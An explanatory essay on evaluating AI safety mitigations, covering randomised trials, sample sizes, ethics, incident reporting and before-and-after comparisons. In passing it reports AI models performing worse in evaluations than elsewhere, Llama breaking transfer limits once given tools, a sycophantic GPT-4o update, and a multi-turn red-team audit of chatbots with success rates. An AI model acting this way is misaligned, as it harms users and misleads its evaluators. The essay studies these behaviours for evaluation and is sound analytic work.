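The most direct comparison of test scores with real use is *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran Ash, a mental health support chatbot, through published safety tests and then examined 20,000 conversations with users who had agreed to share their data. The lead author works for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

Across the tests on suicide and self-harm, Ash failed between 0.4% and 11.3% of the time. To find failures in real use, an AI judge read each conversation four times, looking for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Psychologists then reviewed the conversations that the judge had flagged but Ash's risk detector had missed. They found no suicidal user who had gone without crisis resources, but they found three mentions of self-harm where the user had not received any.

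Three in 20,000 is 0.015%, about 750 times lower than the worst test result, but that comparison is unfair because most real conversations involve no risk. Among the roughly 790 conversations that the judge had flagged, the failure rate was 0.38%, about a thirtieth of the worst test result.

Part of the remaining gap comes from what the tests measured. The 11.3% is the share of suicide-related questions that Ash answered directly, and the questions included harmless ones, such as where to find good online resources. Ash directly answered none of the questions that clinicians rated high-risk and 0.17% of those rated very high-risk. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that directness is not in itself a measure of safety. They also tested the language model alone, not the product people were using, which has a separate detector and crisis banner to protect users.

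The low failure rate in real use is also uncertain, because the psychologists could review only what the judge had flagged. To check for other misses, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the software had classified them, and found no failures. Correcting for imperfect detection raised the estimated number of misses from 3 to at most 5.5. But by the rule of three, a sample of 600 with no failures gives an upper limit of 0.5%, or 100 failures in 20,000 conversations.

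The limit is even weaker for people at risk. If about 790 of the 20,000 conversations involved risk, a random 600 would include only about 24. Finding no failures in those 24 is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%, as high as the worst test result. The random check guards well against large blind spots, but confidence in the 0.38% still depends mostly on the AI judge.

All these figures also concern whether users saw crisis resources. Stamatis and colleagues did not follow users to find out whether they called a crisis line or harmed themselves.

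Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a medical study of more than 300,000 real-world interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. It also notes that models sometimes perform worse in evaluations than elsewhere, which would lead evaluations to understate a dangerous capability.

AI agents act as well as write, so the outcome also depends on whether something stops them. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two older open-weight models access to a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. Llama 3.1 never advised breaking the limit when it could only write, but when it could make transfers, it broke the limit or tried to in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was framed.

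The bank blocked forbidden transfers in one version of the experiment and let them through in another. On requests that involved some arithmetic, Llama attempted violations in 82% of cases with blocking and completed them in 41% without it. These rates come from separate runs, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the share of attempts that were blocked. But a developer who ran the version with blocking and counted only completed transfers would find almost no violations.

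Condom use in HPTN 052 similarly concealed the underlying risk. Completed violations are the right measure of how well the whole system prevents harm, but attempts are a better guide to what would happen if the block failed or somebody deployed the same model without one.

### Tracing harm to a system

Genetic comparison worked for HIV because every infection descends from another person's virus. Suicides and cyberattacks don't descend from an earlier case in this way, and they usually have several causes.

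Conversation logs are the nearest equivalent in AI. Morrin and colleagues describe a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT, including over 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. The chatbot allegedly offered to help him write a suicide note. Logs like these can show what a chatbot wrote and when, but not whether the user would have lived if it had responded differently, because a person in deep distress may be at high risk anyway, and the distress may be why the conversations went on for so long.

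The laboratory that traced infections in HPTN 052 used the viruses of unrelated people as a comparison. The AI equivalent would be to measure how often users who come to no harm have conversations like those of users who do. A kind of exchange that was 20 times as common among users who later harmed themselves as among equally distressed users who did not would deserve serious attention, but one that was equally common in both groups would be no evidence that the chatbot contributed. The developer has the logs of both groups but seldom learns what happened to the users afterwards.

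Logs of misuse may not exist. People can run an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro on their own computers, where its developer can't see how they use it. Investigators may recover a chat history from a suspect's laptop, but only after someone has noticed a crime and identified a suspect.

Courts can order companies to hand over logs, so lawsuits are a good source of detail about single cases, but they are a poor basis for estimating rates. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues estimate that about 0.2% of copyright infringements lead to litigation. A death is far more likely to reach a court than an infringement, but that still depends on whether the family finds the conversations and can afford a lawyer.

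Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians report episodes in which they suspect a chatbot played a part, that patients be invited to donate their transcripts, and that researchers link these to health records of admissions, medication changes and self-harm. They want to move "from anecdotes to denominators and effect sizes". To do that, researchers would also need transcripts and records from users who never became ill, because a register of suspected cases alone has no denominator.

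Linked records would let researchers studying chatbots and mental health measure actual harm, which they cannot do from transcripts. Morrin and colleagues point out that two people can write much the same thing in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. The data would still be observational, though, so distress could confound the results.

### What incident databases miss

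HPTN 052 tested partners routinely, whether or not anyone suspected an infection. Public databases of AI incidents record a harm only if someone notices and reports it. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares two of them, which held 657 and 905 incidents in May 2024. Anyone could submit a report to either, but nobody had an obligation or incentive to.

News coverage determines much of what AI incident databases record. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort news stories, and according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), it also picks up articles about general patterns or potential weaknesses rather than single incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which analyses 1,901 incidents, warns that these databases miss unreported cases and overrepresent large companies in the English-speaking world. A famous product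 may therefore have more recorded incidents than an obscure one that does more harm.

Trends are equally hard to interpret. If a new safeguard halves the number of injuries while growing press interest doubles the share reported, the number of reported injuries stays the same.

### The argument from missing cases, applied to misuse

A developer may point out that nobody has reported an attack carried out with its chatbot since it introduced a filter. As with the Swiss Commission's argument from missing cases, the strength of this one depends on the reporting rate. For an AI-assisted attack, the chance *q* that a case becomes publicly known is a product of three others:

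*q* = P(someone notices the attack) × P(investigators trace it to the chatbot) × P(someone publishes the finding)

Each probability is conditional on the previous step having succeeded. If victims notice half of all attacks, investigators trace a tenth of those to the chatbot and one in five of the traced cases becomes public, *q* is 1%. With no published cases, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the number of attacks at 3/*q*.

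| Chance that an attack becomes known | Upper limit on attacks in a year with no reports | Chance of no reports if there were 40 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | Almost zero |
| 10% | 30 | 2% |
| 1% | 300 | 67% |
| 0.2% | 1,500 | 92% |

Suppose there would be 40 attacks a year without the filter. If one attack in ten becomes known, a year without reports is good evidence that attacks have fallen. If only one in a hundred does, there would probably be no reports even if the filter did nothing.

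The filter may change *q*. It will probably stop clumsy attackers first, the ones investigators would have caught most easily. If attackers responded to the filter only by disguising their attacks, so that *q* fell from 10% to 5% while the number of attacks stayed at 40, the chance of a year without reports would rise from 2% to 14%.

The argument is strongest for harms that are hard to overlook. Almost everyone would notice an attack that shut down a hospital's network, although investigators might never learn which model the attacker had used. But such attacks may be rare. If a product without a filter would lead to one every ten years on average, there is about a 90% chance of a year without one even if the filter does nothing. Morrin and colleagues describe compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, which are much easier to overlook. These harms may be common, but no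 single event prompts anyone to report them, so the absence of reports is very weak evidence that they aren't happening.

Developers can estimate part of *q* instead of guessing it. The blinded review of random Ash conversations did this for missed crisis messages. For misuse, a company could plant known malicious requests among its logs and count how many its monitors catch. That would measure how often the company notices misuse on its own system, but not how often anyone connects a real-world attack to a conversation.

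## Running a randomised trial of a deployed AI mitigation

A developer who switches a safeguard on for randomly chosen users avoids much of the guesswork about unreported harm. If only one attack in a hundred becomes known, the counts in both groups will be far too low, but the ratio between them will still be about right, provided the safeguard doesn't change the share of attacks that become known. Software companies routinely run such comparisons, called A/B tests, in which chance decides which version of a product each user gets. An A/B test of a safeguard would have to count injuries or crimes instead of clicks, and follow people for long enough to see them.

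### What to randomise

| Unit | Example | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Half of the replies to distressed users include a helpline number | Many comparisons per user | One reply affects what the user does next |
| Conversation | Each new chat gets the old or the new filter | Quick results | Users remember earlier chats, and the chatbot may too |
| User | Each account keeps one version for a year | Captures slow harms | People open second accounts and talk to each other |
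| Organisation | Half of the schools using a chatbot get an age restriction | Classmates share a version | Fewer units |
| Region | Half of a country's cities get a fraud filter | Captures harm to people who don't use the product | Very few units |

Showing users a helpline number may have an effect within minutes, so a trial that randomises individual responses could test whether it leads them to call. Emotional dependence builds up over weeks, so detecting it requires keeping each user on one version. Randomising whole schools or cities makes the results less precise, because people in the same place resemble each other. The number of users needed rises by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of users in each school or city and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With schools of 1,000 pupils and a correlation of only 0.001, the number needed roughly doubles.

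In a holdout, everyone gets the new safeguard except a random group, who go without it for a fixed time. In a staggered rollout, everyone gets it in random order, and the company compares those who have it with those still waiting. Companies often release features gradually anyway, so a staggered rollout takes little extra work, but the comparison ends when the last group gets the safeguard.

Some safeguards are voluntary. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), the company introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025 and planned to let adults name a trusted contact. OpenAI can't randomly assign parents to use the controls, but it could invite a random half of parents to try them. Analysts would compare all the invited families with all the others, then divide the difference in harm by the difference in uptake. This estimates the effect on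 families who adopted the controls because of the invitation. It assumes that the invitation affects harm only by changing uptake, and not, for example, by starting a useful conversation at home.

A company can also compare two versions of a safeguard, for example a chatbot that ends a conversation about suicide and one that continues it and gives a helpline number. Every user gets a safeguard, but the trial can't show whether either version is better than having no safeguard.

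Outside researchers can run experiments through browser extensions without the company's help. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes an extension that warns people about potentially concerning chatbot replies. Its before-and-after comparison had participants use their chatbots for a week without warnings and then for a week with them. The extension could instead show warnings to a random half of participants each week. An extension can change only what volunteers see in their browsers, so it could not test a change to the model itself.

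### How many users a trial needs

For a rare harm, the number of users needed in each group is approximately

*n* = 7.84 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ is the risk without the safeguard and *p*₂ the risk with it. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 is the usual cut-off for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists.

Suppose that 1 in 100,000 users suffers a serious harm each year and the safeguard halves that risk. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.000015 / 0.000005², or about 4.7 million users per group. The company would expect about 47 harms in the group without the safeguard and 24 in the group with it. More than 900 million people a week were using ChatGPT in February 2026, so the two groups together would make up about 1% of its users.

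The trial needs many more users if only a tenth of the harm involves the system. Many users who attempt suicide, for example, may never have discussed it with a chatbot. Halving that tenth lowers the total risk only from 10 to 9.5 per million. If investigators can't tell which cases involved the system, they need about 610 million users per group, and two such groups would exceed ChatGPT's weekly audience in February. They need 47 million per group if they can identify those cases and exclude the rest.

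| Situation | Harms per million without the safeguard | With it | Users per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harm passes through the system | 10 | 5 | 4.7 million |
| A tenth does, and investigators can identify it | 1 | 0.5 | 47 million |
| A tenth does, and they cannot identify it | 10 | 9.5 | 610 million |
| Staggered rollout with a one-month gap | 0.83 | 0.42 | 56 million |
| Two versions, one 20% better than the other | 5 (weaker version) | 4 (better version) | 71 million |
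| Invitation that raises uptake from 0 to 20% | 10 (not invited) | 9 (invited) | 149 million |

All of the harm passes through the system except in the second and third rows. Reliable attribution makes the trial 13 times smaller, much as genetic linkage helped HPTN 052. For the largest services, finding enough users is often easier than observing the harm and tracing it to the product. Both would be difficult for a companion app with two million users.

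A company could follow up fewer users by randomising only those who trigger a distress detector. If 1% of users trigger it and they suffer half of all the harm, their yearly risk is 1 in 2,000, and a trial of a safeguard that halves that risk needs only 94,000 people per group. The company would have to screen about 19 million users to find them, but it would need consent and health records from about 190,000. The result would not apply to distressed users whom the detector misses.

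*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper, advises a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims instead of the usual 0.05. This would raise the first trial's size from 4.7 million to 8.0 million people per group. The guidelines allow exceptions for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group, so a large holdout might be exempt.

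In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) keep the 0.05 threshold but ask for a 95% chance of detecting a real effect, because they consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. That would require 7.8 million per group. They also warn against treating a non-significant result as evidence of safety. A developer who says removing a filter makes no difference should show that the whole plausible range of effects lies within limits set in advance.

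### Second accounts, departing users and new models

Suppose 100 people in each group want to commit fraud with a chatbot, and a filter stops 40 of those in its group. Twenty of the 40 open second accounts, which happen to be assigned to the unfiltered group, and succeed. The company counts 60 frauds in the filtered group and 120 in the other, so the filter appears to halve fraud. But 80 of the 100 people first assigned to the filter committed fraud, so it prevented only 20% of their frauds. This interference exaggerates the filter's effect, whereas interference in HIV trials would make the groups more alike.

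It can also hide a benefit. A teenager whose chatbot refuses a request may borrow the phone of a classmate whose chatbot doesn't. The 2026 guidelines recommend choosing a unit of randomisation that matches how effects spread, which for classmates would be the school. Fraudsters have no natural unit, so a company would have to link their accounts through payment details or devices, and would miss some.

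Users who dislike a safeguard may leave for another product. If a fifth of the people at risk leave, the harm recorded in the company's own logs falls by about a fifth, even if the safeguard protects nobody. Researchers therefore have to use surveys or health records to follow everyone they randomised, including people who leave.

The intention-to-treat principle also applies to people who don't use what the trial offers them. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) gave doctors access to an AI assistant for some cases, but not all the doctors used it. Those who used it scored considerably better than those who didn't. Wu and colleagues treat that comparison as exploratory, since the choice to use AI may depend on the doctor's skill and the difficulty of the case. Their main analysis compares cases by whether AI access was assigned, regardless of whether the doctor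 used it.

AI models change faster than most trials can finish. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o within about a year of its launch in ChatGPT. Participants gained access to two new models even during the eight-week trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

The guidelines advise researchers to keep the model version fixed. That is practical in a laboratory, but a company is unlikely to keep millions of customers on an old model for a year. It could instead update both groups on the same day and estimate the safeguard's effect separately for each version. The comparison would remain fair, but the estimates would be less certain because there would be fewer harms per version. If only the group with the safeguard gets the new model, researchers cannot separate the safeguard's effect from the new model's.

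### Harms too rare to count

The number of harms a trial needs to record depends on the size of the effect, however rare the harm is. Detecting a halving of the risk takes about 71 harms across both groups. If an unprotected service would contribute to one catastrophic attack every ten years, and half of its users were placed behind a filter that halved the risk, the trial would take more than 900 years to record 71 attacks, and nobody would let it continue after the first attack.

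Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing such dangers with harmless tasks that require similar skills. Some participants work with ordinary tools such as a search engine, others also have an AI model, and the model also attempts the tasks alone. The "uplift" is the success of people with AI divided by the success of people without it. To test a safeguard, researchers could compare the model's uplift with the safeguard on and off.

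The weak point is the inference from the harmless task to the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest requiring that results on a harmless task predict results on similar tasks, for example by explaining more than 25% of the variation. That could leave nearly three-quarters unexplained, and researchers still could not check the prediction for the dangerous task itself.

Hong and colleagues ran a trial of this kind, randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted tasks that mimic the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

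The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial tested the models, not a mitigation. It was also too small. The planners had expected 40.4% of the AI group and 18.8% of the internet group to succeed. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later pooled analysis estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

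Adding a third group with the classifiers on would have tested the safeguard. But if the models gave little help even with the classifiers off, a null result would not have shown that the classifiers were useless, because there was little help for them to block. Such a trial needs models that clearly help people when the safeguards are off. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so a new trial would be more likely to meet that condition.

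### What researchers have randomised so far

No AI developer appears to have published a holdout that measures whether a safeguard prevents injuries, deaths or crimes. The closest trials vary a behaviour that a mitigation might change. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared sycophantic AI, which flatters and agrees with its users, with more neutral versions. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how strongly a model tried to befriend people. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) tested whether a conversation with a chatbot makes people who post abusive comments behave better.

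| Trial | Participants | What chance decided | Outcome | What it tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, 8 weeks | AI and internet, or internet alone | Laboratory tasks completed | Models without classifiers |
| Wu and colleagues | 101 doctors, 606 treatment plans | No AI, a supplied AI assistant or any resource, in varying order | Plans scored against experts' ratings | AI assistance |
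| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 US adults, 3 weeks | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or none | Participants' own reports | Versions of a behaviour |
| Kirk and colleagues | 3,534 UK adults, one session or 4 weeks | Five strengths of friendliness, with or without memory of past chats | Mainly participants' own reports | Versions of a behaviour and a possible mitigation |
| *Taming Toxic Talk* | People who had posted toxic comments | A chatbot conversation or none | Later posts, moderation and suspensions | A mitigation for a discussion site |

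After three weeks, people in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial who used the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but they did not spend less time with other people. The adjusted P value for satisfaction was 0.022, which the 2026 guidelines would treat as suggestive for a new claim. With about 340 people per group, the trial was too small for the guidelines' large-sample exception. It still shows that researchers can compare two versions of an AI's behaviour over weeks, as a trial of a measure against sycophancy would have to do.

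The choice of comparison group can decide whether AI looks harmful. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin criticises how people have interpreted a study in *Science* that found sycophantic AI harmful. In one of the study's experiments, the researchers told the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A sympathetic friend might have been more flattering than either chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral AI, which offered several perspectives without taking sides, is a fairer standard. The right comparison for a holdout is simpler, since it is the product people would otherwise have used. But to find out whether the safeguard reduces harm in society, investigators also need to know where blocked users go.

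Kirk and colleagues controlled friendliness with a "steering vector", a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to strengthen or weaken one trait. On a 100-point scale, participants at first found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Averaged over the month, people with the friendlier versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended. A company that tested these versions for only a day would have seen most of their appeal but little of the attachment users formed to them.

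Attachment peaked at moderate friendliness, so making a very friendly model somewhat less friendly could increase attachment. Kirk and colleagues also randomised whether the model could see earlier chats, since limiting its memory might reduce attachment. Access to earlier chats made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI compared text with voice and different types of conversation. According to *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), the assigned conditions had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. The second finding is observational even though it comes from a trial, because participants chose how much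 to use the chatbot and loneliness may have led some to use it more. A related paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), combines a randomised trial with an analysis of real ChatGPT use, which shows that a company can do both without giving up its users' privacy.

*Taming Toxic Talk* has the most useful outcome measures for a future holdout. It checked whether moderators removed participants' comments in the following month and, in the second round, whether the site suspended the participants themselves. It found no significant difference from the control group on any measure. Many participants may enjoy talking to a well-meaning chatbot and still behave as before, which a satisfaction survey would not reveal.

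### A company test with the wrong outcome

In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o on a small number of users. Its A/B tests measured ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and the results were good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update. The new model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days, and acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the tests lacked the right signals.

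Randomisation had worked as intended by showing what users liked. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that choosing updates this way will gradually favour models that keep people coming back. Ibrahim and colleagues' results make that plausible, since 54.6% of the 500 people who tried three versions of an AI wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. A safeguard that interrupts a long late-night conversation could fail the usual A/B test because it works. Companies that already have the software to randomise millions of people would need to measure harm as an outcome, and decide before the test how much lost engagement they will accept to reduce it.

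### The ethics of withholding a safeguard

If the safeguard in the first calculation works, a holdout of 4.7 million people would suffer about 24 harms in a year that the safeguard could have prevented. Giving the safeguard to 900 million people would prevent about 4,500. If it does nothing, or makes things worse, the company can learn this from the holdout before other companies copy the safeguard. But if the harm is death, 24 deaths are a lot to accept when the company already has good reason to expect them.

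Equipoise, or uncertainty among experts, also matters for AI safeguards. Few people would accept withholding a helpline number from someone who writes about suicide. It is much less clear whether the chatbot should then end the conversation, so a trial could ethically compare ending it with continuing it.

Safeguards that refuse requests can also do harm, so a filter that blocks medical questions isn't necessarily the safer option. Wu and colleagues estimated that doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of their medical cases, a higher share than following the advice of any AI model they tested. Refusing to answer isn't the same as doing nothing, though, because people can ask elsewhere.

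Both groups can keep a basic level of protection, as couples in HPTN 052 kept their condoms and counselling. Everyone might get the helpline number, while a randomly chosen group also gets an offer to contact a friend. The basic protection prevents some of the harms that the trial would count, so the trial needs more participants. A staggered rollout is easier to defend when a company can't give the safeguard to everyone at once, since a random order is at least as fair as any other.

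The 2026 guidelines call for ethics approval, informed consent and, where possible, giving the control group access to the intervention afterwards. Ordinary A/B tests often run without asking each user. Asking would make the sample less representative, because people who agree may be less distressed or less inclined to commit crimes than those who refuse. A company should also avoid asking people during a crisis, and could seek consent when they open an account. Consent is hardest to arrange for misuse filters, because the future victims of a fraud don't know that a trial exists, unlike the partners at risk in HPTN 052, who had joined the study.

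### Who could stop the trial

The guidelines recommend setting stopping rules in advance, but their examples mostly concern data quality, such as duplicate participants or too many people dropping out. Like HPTN 052, a holdout also needs an independent monitoring board and a stopping rule based on harm. If the group without the safeguard is clearly suffering more harm, the board can recommend giving everyone the safeguard.

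Embedded evaluators could serve as board members. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, would have access similar to employees' and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. These organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and request delays. A delay would be a serious problem if a board had found that users were coming to harm.

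*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued before the October announcement that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The lack of authority matters less for this role than it might seem, because the HPTN 052 board could also only make recommendations. But that board advised investigators in a publicly funded trial, while METR would be advising a company that is judging its own product and could lose money by acting on the advice.

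METR's expertise is in testing models, but a monitoring board would need people who can interpret hospital records and deaths. Embedded evaluators would be better suited to checking that the company assigned users at random, kept each group on the version it reported and omitted no outcomes. A separate board of clinicians and statisticians, with no financial ties to the company, could decide whether to recommend stopping the trial. The contract, signed before the trial begins, should give the board the right to publish its recommendation.

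## Judging an AI mitigation without randomisation

Most published evidence on AI safeguards comes from non-randomised comparisons. A company changes its chatbot for all users and compares the replies before and after, or outside testers compare one product with another. To judge whether the safeguard worked, an analyst has to estimate what would have happened without it, and each design relies on a different assumption to make that estimate.

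### Before and after

The simplest design compares an outcome before a change with the same outcome afterwards. It assumes that nothing else relevant changed in between, which is rarely true of a chatbot.

According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to users in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports three measurements of the result. The company estimated how often replies in real conversations fell short of its guidelines, ran the old and new models on difficult test conversations, and asked clinicians to rate replies.

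| Reduction in undesired replies | Real conversations, against GPT-5 of 15 August | Automated tests, against the previous GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% (from 73% of replies to 8%) | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | 42% |

All nine figures show an improvement, so the replies very probably did get better by OpenAI's standards. The size of the improvement is less clear. The tests use conversations chosen because models tend to fail on them, the clinicians compared the update with an older model, and any two clinicians agreed on only 71% to 77% of replies.

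The estimates from real conversations also depend on a detector that finds the sensitive ones. Suppose it flags 1,000 conversations, of which 100 get a poor reply. If engineers widen the detector and it flags another 1,000 harmless conversations with good replies, the failure rate falls from 10% to 5% although no reply has changed. OpenAI warns that its definitions and tools will change and that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones. The problem is worse for rare events such as explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which only about 0.15% of weekly users show.

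Even a reliable fall in self-harm that October would have been hard to attribute to the new model, because OpenAI also expanded access to crisis lines, sent some sensitive conversations to different models and added reminders to take breaks. A month before the update, OpenAI had also promised parental controls within weeks (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025).

None of OpenAI's figures covers what happened to users after the conversation. D'Rosario (2025), in *AI’s Next Safety Test*, calls for data on those outcomes and points out that the update does little for people in danger from someone else. A woman who asks ChatGPT how to leave a violent partner may get an excellent reply, but it stays in her chat history, where he can read it.

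*Safety Nudges*, the browser extension that warns people about questionable chatbot replies, had a better baseline. In the first week it checked replies but hid its warnings, so the researchers could compare what 45 participants wrote after similar replies with and without a visible warning. It flagged 43% of replies in the first week and 44% in the second, so the replies had probably not changed much. Participants challenged the chatbot, checked a fact or asked for a source after 8.7% of hidden warnings and 10.8% of visible ones.

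That increase could easily be due to chance (P = 0.32), and the researchers call their behavioural results descriptive. Every participant had the hidden week first, so anything else that changed between the weeks could have affected the comparison. In the second week participants could also earn up to $40 for rating warnings, which gave them a reason to notice warnings that ordinary users would not have had. Yet 44 of the 45 said the tool had made them more aware of potential harms, so a developer who relied on *Safety Nudges*' survey alone would have concluded that it worked.

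### Trends and comparison groups

An interrupted time series uses many measurements on each side of the change instead of one. The analyst fits a line such as

*harm* = *a* + *bt* + *cD* + *dD*(*t* − *T*)

where *t* is time, *T* is the date of the change and *D* is 0 before it and 1 after. The slope *b* is the existing trend, *c* is any sudden jump at the change and *d* is any lasting bend in the trend. The design assumes that the old trend would have continued, and that nothing else happened at *T*. It can therefore deal with a steady decline but not with parental controls that arrive in the same month.

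Difference-in-differences adds a comparison group that did not get the safeguard:

effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

The change in group B is used to estimate how group A would have changed without the measure. Suppose State A requires chatbots to verify ages from July, and the law has no effect on injuries. The table gives injuries per million teenagers in each quarter.

| State | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Change in average |
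|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the law | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 95 to 75, or −20 |
| B, without it | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 55 to 35, or −20 |
| C, without it | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | No change |

A before-and-after comparison suggests that the law reduced injuries by 21%. Subtracting the change in State B gives the right answer, −20 − (−20) = 0. But an analyst who uses State C instead gets −20 and wrongly credits the law, because injuries were already falling in A but not in C. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Earlier data can reveal a bad comparison group, as the first two quarters do here for State C, but they can't prove that trends that were parallel until July would have stayed parallel without the law.

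Whether trends are parallel also depends on the scale. In percentage terms, injuries fell by 36% in State B but only 21% in State A, so an analyst who compares ratios would conclude that the useless law had raised injuries by 24%.

Legal differences between places could support real studies of this kind. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) note in *Online Harms AI Audit* that Anthropic restricts Claude to adults but enforces this proactively only where it can rely on app-store age-verification laws, which exist in certain US states. In Italy, a data-protection rule requires ChatGPT users to verify their age within 60 days of a prompt or lose features. Researchers could compare self-harm among teenagers in places with and without such rules, before and after the rules took effect.

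The evaluation would also need a negative control, which is an outcome or group that the measure should not affect. In British Columbia, the negative control was syphilis. For an age law, it could be self-harm among 30-year-olds in the same states, since the law should not affect them. If their self-harm fell too, something other than the law, such as a new crisis service, probably contributed.

A company may find it simpler to apply one state's rule everywhere, which would protect the comparison group too and hide the rule's effect. Self-harm that never involved a chatbot would also dilute the effect, as it would in a randomised trial.

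### Cut-offs in age and risk scores

When a rule applies on one side of a threshold, researchers can compare people just below it with people just above. A user one month short of 18 differs little from one a month past it. If harm jumps at 18, the rule is a likely cause, provided nothing else changes at that age and people can't choose which side they are on.

Both conditions are doubtful for AI. Many people leave school or move to adult health services at about 18. None of the four companies in the McGill University audit by Steel and colleagues verifies age at sign-up, so a 16-year-old can enter an earlier date of birth. The teenagers who do this may be the ones most determined to use the product.

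Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. The following January, it and Google agreed to settle a lawsuit over a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. The ban almost certainly reduced harm to teenagers on Character.AI itself, since it removed most of what they did there. To find out whether it made them safer overall, researchers would have to use health records or surveys to compare 17-year-olds, who were subject to the ban, with 18-year-olds, who were not, and include those who moved to another chatbot. Without such a comparison, the ban is evidence only that teenagers' access changed.

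A predicted-age score may give a better cut-off for comparing users than a birthday does. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a plan to predict whether each user is under 18 and give those predicted to be under 18 a more protected version of ChatGPT. The company began using such a model in January 2026. It uses signals such as the age of the account and the time of day a person is active, and users can't easily aim for a particular score. Those just above and just below the cut-off should therefore be much alike, until misclassified adults lift the restrictions with a selfie or an identity document. Analysts can deal with that by comparing everyone according to their original score, as in an intention-to-treat analysis.

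The same method could solve the worst problem in studying crisis messages, which is that distress triggers them. If a detector shows the message to users who score 0.80 or more, users at 0.79 don't see it but are nearly as distressed as those at 0.81. Comparing these two groups covers only borderline cases, so it can't show whether the message helps people in the most danger. It also requires the company's scores and records of harm from another source.

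### Comparing products and versions

Steel and colleagues had an AI model try to draw harmful content out of four other chatbots over as many as 20 turns. The topics came from a Canadian online safety bill and included self-harm, terrorism and the bullying of children. Of 420 attacks, 145 succeeded. The researchers tested most products through both the public app and the API, the plainer version that companies sell to developers.

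| Product | Attacks that succeeded, API | Attacks that succeeded, app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | Not available | 5% |

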